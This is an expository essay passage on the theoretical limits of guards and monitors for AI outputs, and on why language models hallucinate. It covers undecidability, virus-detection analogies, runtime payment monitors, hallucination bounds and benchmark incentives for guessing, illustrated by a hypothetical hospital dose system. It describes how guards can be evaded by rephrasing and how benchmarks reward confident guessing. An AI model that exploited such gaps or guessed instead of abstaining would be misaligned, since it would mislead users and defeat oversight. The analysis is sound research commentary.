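| Any phrase on a fixed list | Yes | The guard only has to search the text |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can list all the true ones |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No | Rice's theorem, in the version for actions |
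| Programs that perform it within 1,000 steps | Yes | The guard can run the program for 1,000 steps in isolation |
| Messages that lead an ideal follower of instructions to a harmful action | No | A message could tell the follower to carry out any program |

The ideal follower of instructions in the proof carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No human reader can do this, and Amer and colleagues say their result is not a theorem about persuasion. It does not prove that no filter can catch manipulative or dangerous advice. Such filters do make errors, but evidence for that has to come from tests.

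Most of the hospital's rules are decidable. Suppose each answer repeats the query, so that the text alone determines whether the dose is right. A guard can then enforce a rule against exceeding the listed maximum exactly, by comparing two numbers. A rule against every wrong dose is harder to enforce, because nobody has fully specified the right dose for every patient. That difficulty comes from gaps in medical knowledge and in the specification, not from the theorem.

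### Where the theorem stops

A model whose answers have a maximum length can produce only a finite number of them, and every finite set is decidable. So an exact guard exists for any such model, whatever the policy. But the guard could be an astronomically long list of verdicts, and for an undecidable policy, no single method produces the right guard for every length limit. An exact guard may also be too slow. Amer and colleagues cite a result by Ball and colleagues, who showed under cryptographic assumptions that efficient filters need not exist in such cases.

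A time limit on programs has a similar effect. Whether a program opens the safe within an hour is decidable, because someone can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and watch for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can't always find out faster from the program's text. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction arrives before the hour is up, the program still has time to make it wrong. Any checker must therefore take roughly the full hour on some programs, or else give a wrong answer or no answer on some of them.

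Limited memory also makes every question about a program decidable in principle, but there can be far too many cases to check in practice. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives the example of a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory. It can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² different states, a 39,457-digit number, and a checker that waits for a state to recur might have to go through all of them. *The Two Boundaries* makes a similar calculation for agents, with up to Mᴺᴷ cases for N tools, M settings and K steps. Five tools, ten settings and ten steps give 10⁵⁰ cases. But some guarantees don't require examining every case separately. For example, an agent without access to the payment system will make no payments through it.

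The theorem's most important limit for deployment decisions is that it counts misjudged strings without giving a minimum for how often they occur. Amer and colleagues show that the average error rate can be arbitrarily low. For any distribution of outputs, some finite list covers all but a tiny share δ of what the model emits. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs on that list lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks less than a share δ of outputs. With δ at 1 in 1,000, the hospital's guard would wrongly block fewer than 10 of the 10,000 daily answers on average. Somebody would still have to work out which answers on the list are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every list. A low average is also weak evidence of how the guard performs against people who try to get past it, and Amer and colleagues have a separate formula for that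 case.

Pérez-Acle tested how often the obstacle appears, using 2.2 million random programs and some that he designed to contradict their checker. He concludes that it is "adversarial rather than typical", and that a short test usually gives the right verdict on random programs. Random programs are not a sample of what AI agents write, so the result doesn't give an error rate for any real guard. But it shows that an undecidable question can be easy to answer for most of the programs tested.

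### Reading the program or stopping the payment

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property. Suppose a shop's agent writes small programs to handle complaints and may refund at most $500 a day in total. It submits two programs. One refunds $40 for a broken lamp. The other searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and refunds $10,000 if it finds one.

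A guard that reads the programs in advance can approve the lamp refund at once. It must either block the other program, which is harmless if the conjecture is true, or approve it without knowing whether the limit will hold. The shop could sensibly block it anyway, but by Rice's theorem no guard can judge every such program correctly.

Now suppose the payment service keeps a running total and rejects any refund that would take the day's total above $500. Both programs are allowed to run. The lamp refund goes through, bringing the total to $40. The search may run for years, and if it ever tries to pay out $10,000, the service rejects the payment. Nobody needs to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, because the service only has to add two numbers and compare the sum with $500.

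Amer and colleagues call such a mechanism a *monitor*, and prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide whether a finite sequence of actions breaks the rule. The refund limit meets this condition, so a monitor can enforce it exactly as payments are made, even though whether a program obeys the limit is undecidable from the program's text. *Intent-Driven Computing* objects that runtime monitors see effects after execution, when the damage may already be done. This objection applies to a monitor that reads a log afterwards, but not to one that every payment must pass through.

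The guarantee holds only if the shop can list the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every one of them. If the agent can also issue gift cards through another service, the refund limit offers little protection. The guarantee also covers only violations of the rule, and a $40 refund to a fraudster is within the limit. A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce a duty to act, such as answering every customer.

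Some harmful actions, such as writing a file or sending an e-mail, can't be recognized as harmful without checking their content, because the harm may lie in what the text says. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that must evaluate a text before delivering it faces the same limit as a guard. The hospital's system delivers text to a nurse, so intercepting the delivery gives no more protection than checking the answer. If the hospital connected the system directly to an infusion pump, a limit on the pump's rate would be an exact monitor for overdoses above that rate.

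### Virus detection as a test case

Computer security has had a theorem of this kind for four decades. In November 1983 Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote an experimental program that copied itself into other programs. His adviser, Len Adleman, suggested the name "virus". With permission, Cohen released the program in five controlled attacks on a shared university computer. It gained full control of the system in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes.

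Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can identify every virus without error. If a perfect detector D existed, someone could write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D reports that it is not a virus. D would be wrong either way, because the program infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus and spreads if D classifies it as harmless.

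In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) repeated the proof but observed that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. His own virus began with the line 1234567, so a scanner could look for that line. An attacker who knew this could change the line to 123456, and the scanner would miss the virus. Cohen expected that defenders would have to accept false alarms and missed viruses, that attackers would learn to stay below the thresholds for suspicion, and that both sides would keep adapting.

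An antivirus industry grew despite Cohen's impossibility result. The January 1992 issue of *Virus Bulletin*, a specialist journal, reported on a conference of anti-virus developers and included a comparative test of scanners. Virus writers altered their programs to evade particular scanners, and some wrote viruses that encrypted each copy differently so that scanners could not detect them by searching for a fixed string of text. As Evans describes, vendors have to balance false alarms, which annoy customers, against missed viruses. In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Bergstra and Ponse (2004) replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a risk assessment that is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

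The theorem correctly ruled out a perfect virus scanner, but it didn't establish how many viruses scanners would miss or whether people would find scanners worth having. Cohen's broader forecast has been less accurate. He thought that sharing on general-purpose systems might be incompatible with security against viruses, and that isolation was the only provably safe policy. He may still be right if security means that no infection ever occurs, but people kept sharing software and accepted that some infections would result.

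Cohen also argued that detecting viruses by their behaviour is undecidable, whereas Evans sees no theoretical reason why behavioural detectors could not be perfect. Distinguishing actions from content largely resolves this disagreement. A monitor can stop every program from modifying another program's file, but it cannot, in general, stop only the modifications that contain a virus. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable programs. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus by his definition, and whether a given run is an attack depends on the source code it receives.

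The diagonal argument matters more in practice here than in the hospital, because a virus writer can buy the scanner, test a program against it and revise the program until it passes. The claim that "for every detector there is a program that defeats it" then fairly describes what routinely happens. Real virus writers rarely needed Cohen's self-referring trick, since changing a few characters was often enough. Users who can rephrase a request as often as they like can defeat a chatbot's guard in the same way.

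Whether the comparison should reassure anyone about AI depends partly on how much harm a missed detection does. After a virus infection, the victim can often restore files from a backup, and the vendor can update the scanner. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use smartphones every day without proof that they are safe, but doubt that people would have the same confidence in a superintelligent machine. Their doubt is reasonable, but it depends on how capable such a machine would be and how much damage a single failure could do, which computability theory does not measure.

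## Proofs that put a number on error, and the option of not answering

A proof that a system errs on at least 18% of a certain kind of question would be far more useful to a hospital than a proof that it errs somewhere. If the hospital tolerates at most one wrong answer in 10,000, and the proof covers the questions its nurses ask, the hospital can reject the system without testing it. Diagonal arguments can't establish an error rate like this because they include no information about how often each input occurs.

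*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of training facts that appear only once. The proof's setting had no prompts and no option of saying "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, added both.

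### Estimating what the training data left out

Both papers build on an idea of Alan Turing's, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species that isn't on her list. To see why, imagine that she crosses out one of the 100 records at random and checks whether the species still appears among the other 99. It is missing only if she crossed out one of the 20, so the chance is 20%. The next bird is in almost the same position as the one she crossed out. Statisticians call the probability of meeting something new the *missing mass*.

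The same reasoning works for facts. Famous people's birthdays appear in thousands of texts, but many others appear only in a single obituary. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays state one that occurs nowhere else in the data (the singleton rate), then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A formula in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* puts the singleton rate from 100 million examples within about 0.11 percentage points of the missing mass, with 99% probability.

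The missing mass does harm only if the model states birthdays it has never seen. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and so to write like the people who wrote it. People who write obituaries know the date of birth and state it, so a model that states dates as often as they do has to make some up.

### From judging statements to producing them

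The Nature paper's central idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. For each question, the plausible outputs fall into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For a question about someone's birthday, V contains the correct date and "I don't know", and E contains the 364 other dates.

Now imagine an exam in which half of the items are valid outputs, as common as they are in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. The task is to label each item as valid or wrong. Any language model can take this exam, because it assigns a probability to every output. The examiner counts an output as "labelled valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of items the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the share of errors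 among the outputs that the model itself produces. Theorem 1 states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof has a case for each of the two ways to fail an item. In one, the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

In the other, the model gives a valid output too low a probability, and this is where δ matters. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold of 1/|E| and the share of the training text made up of those same outputs. If δ is zero, the model must put as much probability below the threshold as the training text has there. Valid outputs can't take up much of that probability, since each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E| and together they get at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

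A small δ is a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster whose average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to better predict the training text. If δ were large, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would improve those predictions.

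### The 18% bound, term by term

Theorem 3 applies this to what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to all other questions, so no pattern can help. For any training method and N training examples, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose that 20% of the examples are singletons, that each birthday has 364 wrong dates, that there are 100 million examples, and that the model is perfectly calibrated. The terms are then:

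- sr, the singleton rate, is 0.20.
- 2/min|E_c| is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The 2 counts the valid responses to each question, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.
- (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146. It allows for chance in which facts happened to enter the training data.
- δ is 0.

Subtracting gives 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18, so at least about 18% of the model's responses to such questions are false. This lower bound could not be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate in this example is at most about 20.1%. That model memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random.

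That construction also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. The model learns how often writers decline to answer a question, which has little to do with whether the model can answer it correctly.

The bound is useful only with a lot of data. With one million examples, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the bound drops to roughly 8%. With 100,000 examples, the bound is below zero, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be negative. A hospital that trained a small model on its own records couldn't use the theorem to predict how often the model would err.

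### Which questions and models the bound covers

Most dose questions are not about arbitrary facts. The maximum daily dose of paracetamol appears in countless texts, and a dose by body weight follows from a rule. The singleton rate for such questions is close to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors on them. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about capital cities, which models rarely get wrong. The theorem is relevant to an interaction between two rare medicines that only one case report describes. It is also loosely relevant to how much insulin a certain patient received this morning. No training text contains that answer, so a model without the patient's record can only guess or abstain.

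A bound of zero doesn't guarantee a low error rate either. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, such as personal web pages and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

A separate proof sets a minimum error rate for models that are too crude for their task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He" both end in "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It is therefore wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

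The theorem also assumes that each question comes up as often in use as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors where it fails. That seems right for a model that is asked many unfamiliar questions, but if a hospital used a system only for common medicines, the mismatch would reduce errors.

The last condition, calibration, is the easiest to avoid. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to everything, while abstentions make up only 10% of the training text. The model makes no errors, but it abstains 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero. Theorem 1 holds for every language model, but it guarantees errors only in those that still imitate the training text closely. Companies usually train a model further before selling it, so that it follows instructions and avoids falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues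 write that a model after such training should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

A model can be called "poorly calibrated" here because its stated confidence is inaccurate, or because it makes definite statements less often than its training text does. A hospital would like the stated confidence to be accurate, so that answers marked as 95% certain are right 95% of the time. Training a model to abstain need not damage that. It only requires the model to make fewer definite statements than the people who wrote its training text, because they knew things that it doesn't. Even accurate confidence is not enough to prevent hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gave only wrong answers and marked each as 0% certain would have no calibration error.

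Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested both parts of the theory in controlled simulations. As they raised the share of facts that appear once, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about zero. They then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data. This halved hallucinations in some cases and helped most when many facts appeared only once. The training set had only about 5,000 examples, far fewer than commercial models use, so the results support the mechanism but don't give a hallucination rate for any product.

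### How "not inevitable" became "inevitable"

In September 2025, soon after the first version of this work appeared, Computerworld ran the headline "OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws". But OpenAI's announcement had listed "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception, because models can abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 version of the paper, describes a system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and answers "I don't know" to anything else.

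In the same announcement, Kalai and colleagues explain pretraining by imagining photos of pets labeled with the pets' birthdays. No program could learn to predict those labels, and they call some errors "inevitable" in that setting. A reader who misses the word "pretraining", or who thinks the concession that accuracy will never reach 100% is about hallucination, could easily conclude what the headline says.

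The theorem gives a reason not to use a model straight from pretraining as a reference work on obscure facts, but no reason to think that a later version must make the same errors. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion that later versions can avoid them, and the fact that models can abstain doesn't show that OpenAI's own models do so often enough.

### When it pays to answer

Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs L points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability q can expect

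q − L(1 − q)

points from answering. This is more than zero exactly when q is greater than L/(1 + L). The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold t = L/(1 + L).

With no penalty (L = 0), t is 0 and every guess is worth making. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, t is 50%. A penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. If the hospital judges a wrong dose to be 999 times as bad as a correct one is good, its system should answer only when it is more than 99.9% sure. No theorem can determine L, because it depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift.

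Most tests of language models set L to zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used evaluations and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers choose between models partly on these scores, so a model that guesses when uncertain has an advantage. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

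Kalai and colleagues tested whether a different scoring rule would reward caution by putting the SimpleQA questions to four leading models in February 2026. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They scored the results by plain accuracy, without telling the model any rule, and also with a penalty of one point per error, which they stated in the question. The wrong-answer column below is calculated from their scores for the runs without a stated rule.

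| Model | Plain accuracy, without and with the check | Share of wrong answers, without and with | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.28, 0.09 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.14 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.47, 0.15 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.14, 0.17 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two thirds of the errors, but it also removed ten correct answers per hundred questions. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it, even though it raised the scores of all four models under the stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main evaluations to state their penalties. They doubt that another specialised hallucination test would change much while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing.

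The results at higher penalties give less support to the view that models can just abstain. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for an error, all four models abstained more than before, but without the check each still scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. These models have since been replaced, and SimpleQA is much harder trivia than a typical dose query. Still, a hospital would need a penalty far above 9, and it can't assume that putting such a rule in the instructions will make a model follow it.

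### How much the guessing rate varies

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health and law (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that half of those responses were wrong answers, not that half of all the model's answers were false.

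In autumn 2026 this rate ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published three weeks later, reports 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. No mathematical law explains the gap between Google's models and OpenAI's, so it must come from how the companies built and trained them.

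Changes within one company's models support the same conclusion. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) measured a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ten months later, Gemini 4 Argon scored 15% on the same version of the test. A user can also affect the rate by changing the reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at the high setting and 4% at the medium setting.

A low rate does not always mean that a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, reached 8%. Kalai and colleagues explain that a weaker model can have a low rate because a model with no ability in Māori can safely decline every question in the language, whereas one with a little ability has to assess each answer separately.

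The share of *all* questions that a model gets wrong is more informative for a buyer, and it can be calculated from the published accuracy and net score (correct minus wrong answers). The next table shows this share, along with what the score would be if wrong answers carried a heavier penalty. The rescoring uses the same answers, but a model told of the heavier penalty might have abstained more.

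| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score, L = 1 | Score if L = 3 | Score if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 12% | 67 | about 43 | about −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 54 | about 44 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 46 | about 42 | about 29 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the test because it knows so much, although these figures suggest that it gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. At a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the models score about the same. At a penalty of 9, the order is reversed, and Fable 5.2 does worse than a system that never answers. The model that ranks first on the test may therefore be the worst of the three for a hospital ward, and a ranking is of little use to a hospital unless it penalizes wrong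 answers about as heavily as the hospital would.

The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the firm's main index, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. With these weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results gains from a guess only if the guess has more than roughly a 58% chance of being right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though it affects only one of the index's nine tests.

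### What silence costs

Abstaining can reduce a model's errors, but it leaves more questions unanswered. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly on the older version of AA-Omniscience, and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Their hallucination rates of 15% and 51% mean that Argon was wrong on about 7 or 8 questions in 100 and Astra on about 19. Argon left around 42 in 100 without a full answer, and Astra about 18. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, their net scores were 42 and 43, so Argon's caution almost entirely offset Astra's extra knowledge.

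The invented hospital faces the same choice over the 300 hard queries a day that its system could pass to a pharmacist. The system would have got 220 of them right and 80 wrong. If an unanswered query scores zero, passing on all 300 gives up 220 points to avoid 80 errors, which is worthwhile if L is greater than 220/80, or 2.75. For a wrong dose, L is surely higher than that.

In practice the pharmacist will usually answer a query that the system leaves unanswered, but this takes time. At three minutes each, the 300 queries take 15 hours of work a day, about two full-time posts. If each abstention loses c points to account for work and delay, the threshold for answering falls from L/(1 + L) to (L − c)/(1 + L). If the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 and there is no penalty for abstaining, the system should answer when it is more than 99% sure. At night, with one pharmacist on call and patients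 waiting in pain, c might be 10, which lowers the threshold to 89%. With a fixed threshold, the system could therefore answer too many queries at noon and too few at night.

All of this assumes that the system can tell its weak answers from its strong ones. In the example, the 300 queries it passes to the pharmacist contain errors at 27 times the system's average rate. If it chose 300 queries at random, they would contain about 3 of the 100 errors, and the pharmacist's 15 hours would be almost wasted. A system that is 99% sure of every answer would never answer if it had to meet a threshold of 99.9%. Tests on real queries are needed to show whether a given system sorts its answers well enough.

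### Proofs that caution costs breadth or information

Some theorists have tried to prove that avoiding error always requires giving something up. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies programs that see examples from an unknown set of strings and must produce more strings from that set, as in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. The new strings have to be valid, and as the examples accumulate, the program should become able to produce *all* the valid ones, a requirement called breadth. The paper proves that for most collections of possible sets, a large class of models, including those that predict the next word, cannot meet both requirements.

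Suppose the examples so far are 2, 4 and 8. The valid strings might be the powers of two or all even numbers. A cautious program outputs only strings that are valid either way, such as 16 and 32, so it will never produce 6. A less cautious program might output 6 and be wrong. With two candidates, more examples remove this risk, but with some infinite collections of candidates the risk never disappears.

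How much this matters depends on whether the application needs breadth. A novelist's assistant needs to produce varied sentences, but a dose system needs only one correct answer per query and can always word it the same way, such as "500 mg twice a day". The impossibility also depends on the program seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that both goals become achievable when it also sees invalid examples labelled as such. Developers provide something like that when they train a model on people's corrections, although they can label only a small part of what a model might say.

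Karpowicz makes a broader claim in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025). He treats a model's work on an answer as an auction in which its parts bid with the knowledge they hold. He concludes from results about auctions that no model can always be truthful, conserve information, reveal all the relevant knowledge it has, and give the best answer that this knowledge allows, all at the same time.

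The auction comparison may not fit neural networks. The theorem Karpowicz borrows from economics is about people with private information and competing interests, who may gain by misreporting what they know. The parts of a neural network have no such interests, since training adjusts them all towards a single goal. Karpowicz also gives arguments that don't rely on this theorem, so his result may hold anyway. But even if it does, a model has to give up only one of the four properties, and that need not be truthfulness. For example, a dose system that withholds an uncertain answer reveals less than it could, and the nurse has to phone the pharmacist, but the patient doesn't receive a wrong dose.

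## Which inputs will arrive: worst case, typical use, changed conditions and attack

Whether a system answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains depends on the questions it receives. The hospital's dose system might do well on an adult ward, badly in a newborn unit that opened last week, and worse still if somebody tries to mislead it. A proof that the system will make infinitely many errors doesn't show how its performance differs between these situations.

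### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They apply the construction in Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2 to a list of all computable models, which gives a single ground truth under which every model errs on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute this ground truth, because a program that did would be a model on the list.

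A program can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail extremely rarely. Suzuki and colleagues illustrate this with whole numbers whose probability halves at each step. One example is the number of heads before the first tail when someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly. The count is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and m or more with probability (1/2)ᵐ. A program that fails on every number from 20 upwards fails on infinitely many numbers, but a count that high comes up only about once in a million tries.

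Their main theorem is that training can make errors this rare for any ground truth at all, including one that no program can compute. There is a training method such that, for every ground truth, every input distribution μ and any two small numbers ε and ε′, a large enough set of examples produces a model h with

HP_μ(h) < ε, with probability at least 1 − ε′.

HP_μ(h) is again the model's error rate, and ε′ allows for chance variation in which examples the training data contain. The theorem requires that the training inputs come from μ, the distribution of inputs in use, and that every training answer be acceptable.

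Suzuki and colleagues prove the theorem with a very simple method they call the Rote Memorizer. It stores every training question with its answer, returns the stored answer when someone asks that question, and returns an empty text otherwise. Given enough examples, it will have stored nearly every question that is likely to arrive. The proof allows errors on inputs above a certain length and on the rarest shorter inputs, with each group contributing at most half of the permitted error rate.

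Since every stored answer is correct, the memoriser never gives a false answer. All its "hallucinations" are empty replies, which the definition counts as errors unless an empty reply is acceptable. So the theorem also shows that, with enough data, a system that never gives a false answer can answer nearly everything people ask it. The memoriser closely resembles the database system that Kalai and colleagues describe.

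### What the guarantee costs in data

"Enough data" can be a great deal. If the hospital knows how long its queries tend to be, a formula in the paper gives a sufficient number of training examples:

m = (|Σ|ⁿ⁺¹ / q) × ln(|Σ|ⁿ⁺¹ / 2q).

Here |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet, n is the longest input length the memoriser handles, and q is the chance that an input is longer than n. This many examples guarantee that the error rate stays within any chosen limit above 2q, with a chance of failure also just above 2q.

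For example, the alphabet could have 27 symbols (the letters and the space), with a maximum query length of 20 characters and a 0.5% chance of a longer query. The query "paracetamol dose kid" uses all 20 characters.

- 27²¹ is about 1.14 × 10³⁰.
- Dividing by 0.005 gives about 2.3 × 10³².
- The logarithm is about 73.8.
- The product is about 1.7 × 10³⁴ training examples.

This much data would guarantee an error rate of just over 1%, roughly what the hypothetical hospital's system already has. At 10,000 queries a day, the hospital would need about 5 × 10²⁷ years to collect it.

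Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the amount of data any method needs must grow exponentially with the length of the inputs. If nothing is known about the lengths, then for any method and any fixed amount of data, there is some ground truth and input distribution for which the average error rate is at least one half.

They don't claim that the theorem guarantees reliability. They write that the huge numbers don't mean real language models need that much data, and that they aim to rebut the practical conclusions people draw from diagonal arguments. The theorem does rebut the inference from "this model errs on infinitely many inputs" to "this model errs often", and it holds even for the ground truths that the diagonal arguments construct.

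Suzuki and colleagues also conclude that, where hallucinations do cause trouble, people should blame the data or the algorithm, not an "innate" limit, and that developers should therefore keep improving both. The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "too little data" includes cases in which nobody could ever gather enough. Knowing that the limit isn't innate would do little to help a hospital whose system fails because it lacks 10³⁴ examples.

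One defence of ignoring tiny probabilities draws on data compression. Claude Shannon showed that engineers can shorten messages by giving short codes only to the likely ones. The messages left without a code may far outnumber the rest, but their total probability is negligible, so engineers accept the risk of losing one. The comparison works when every lost message does about the same harm, which may not be true in a hospital, where the rarest queries may concern the sickest patients.

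### No free lunch, and why learning works anyway

The memoriser needs so much data because it never generalises. It learns nothing about the dose for a 61 kg patient from the doses for 60 kg and 62 kg patients. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Suzuki and colleagues use in their proofs, shows that no other learner is reliably better without assumptions about the ground truth.

Suppose there are 20 medicines, each either safe or unsafe to take with grapefruit, and a program has seen the correct answers for 10 of them. Each of the other 10 medicines is safe in exactly half of the possible ways to complete the list and unsafe in the other half, so any answer the program gives for it is wrong in half of them. Averaged over all completions, the program gets 5 of the 20 medicines wrong, so there must be at least one completion on which it gets at least 5 wrong. With k possible answers per question,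 the average error rate is (k − 1)/(2k), which approaches one half as k grows.

The weak point is the assumption that all completions are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that it makes training data useless as evidence from the start. If it were true, seeing a thousand patients recover on a medicine would give no reason to expect the next one to recover.

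Real data have patterns, and *Kolmogorov complexity* measures them as the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A table of doses for 1,000 body weights has low complexity if every row follows the rule "ten milligrams per kilogram", because a one-line program can print the table. Random data almost never compress like this. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are too few short descriptions. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), real-world datasets are highly compressible, and neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. A learner with that bias can infer the other 990 rows of the dose table from ten.

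But the preference that makes learning possible also produces errors. The simplest rule that fits the first ten rows may be wrong for a patient whose kidneys have failed. Bowen Xu calls hallucination "a byproduct of generalization" for this reason. A model that extends a pattern to new cases will sometimes extend it too far, and the memoriser avoids this only by giving no answers for them. The no-free-lunch theorem is therefore poor evidence that a dose system will fail, but it does show that the system's success depends on patterns in the hospital's queries, which may not last.

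### A hard problem with easy instances

Engineers have relied on such patterns for decades to solve satisfiability problems, one of the kinds of problem on which Xu and colleagues expect models to hallucinate. Probably no method solves every instance quickly, but *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports that modern solvers routinely handle real-world logical formulas with millions of variables.

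"Typical" here has to mean typical of the real work, not average over all formulas. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) points out that the solvers need exponential time on random formulas, although engineers used them to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. A buyer who tested a solver on random formulas would have rejected a useful tool. In Pérez-Acle's experiment with program checkers, by contrast, the random cases were the easy ones. Random inputs can make a tool look worse or better than it is in use, so a test has to use a sample of the real work.

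It is not clear why the industrial formulas are so easy to solve. A popular explanation was that their variables fall into communities, with many links inside each community and few between them. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proved that formulas with good community structure can still be as hard as any others. It also proved that many random formulas designed to imitate industrial ones are too hard for the standard type of solver. Some other feature of the real formulas must therefore help. The engineers are confident because the solvers have worked so far, but that record covers only formulas like those they have already tried. People have also built much smaller formulas that are very hard for the same solvers.

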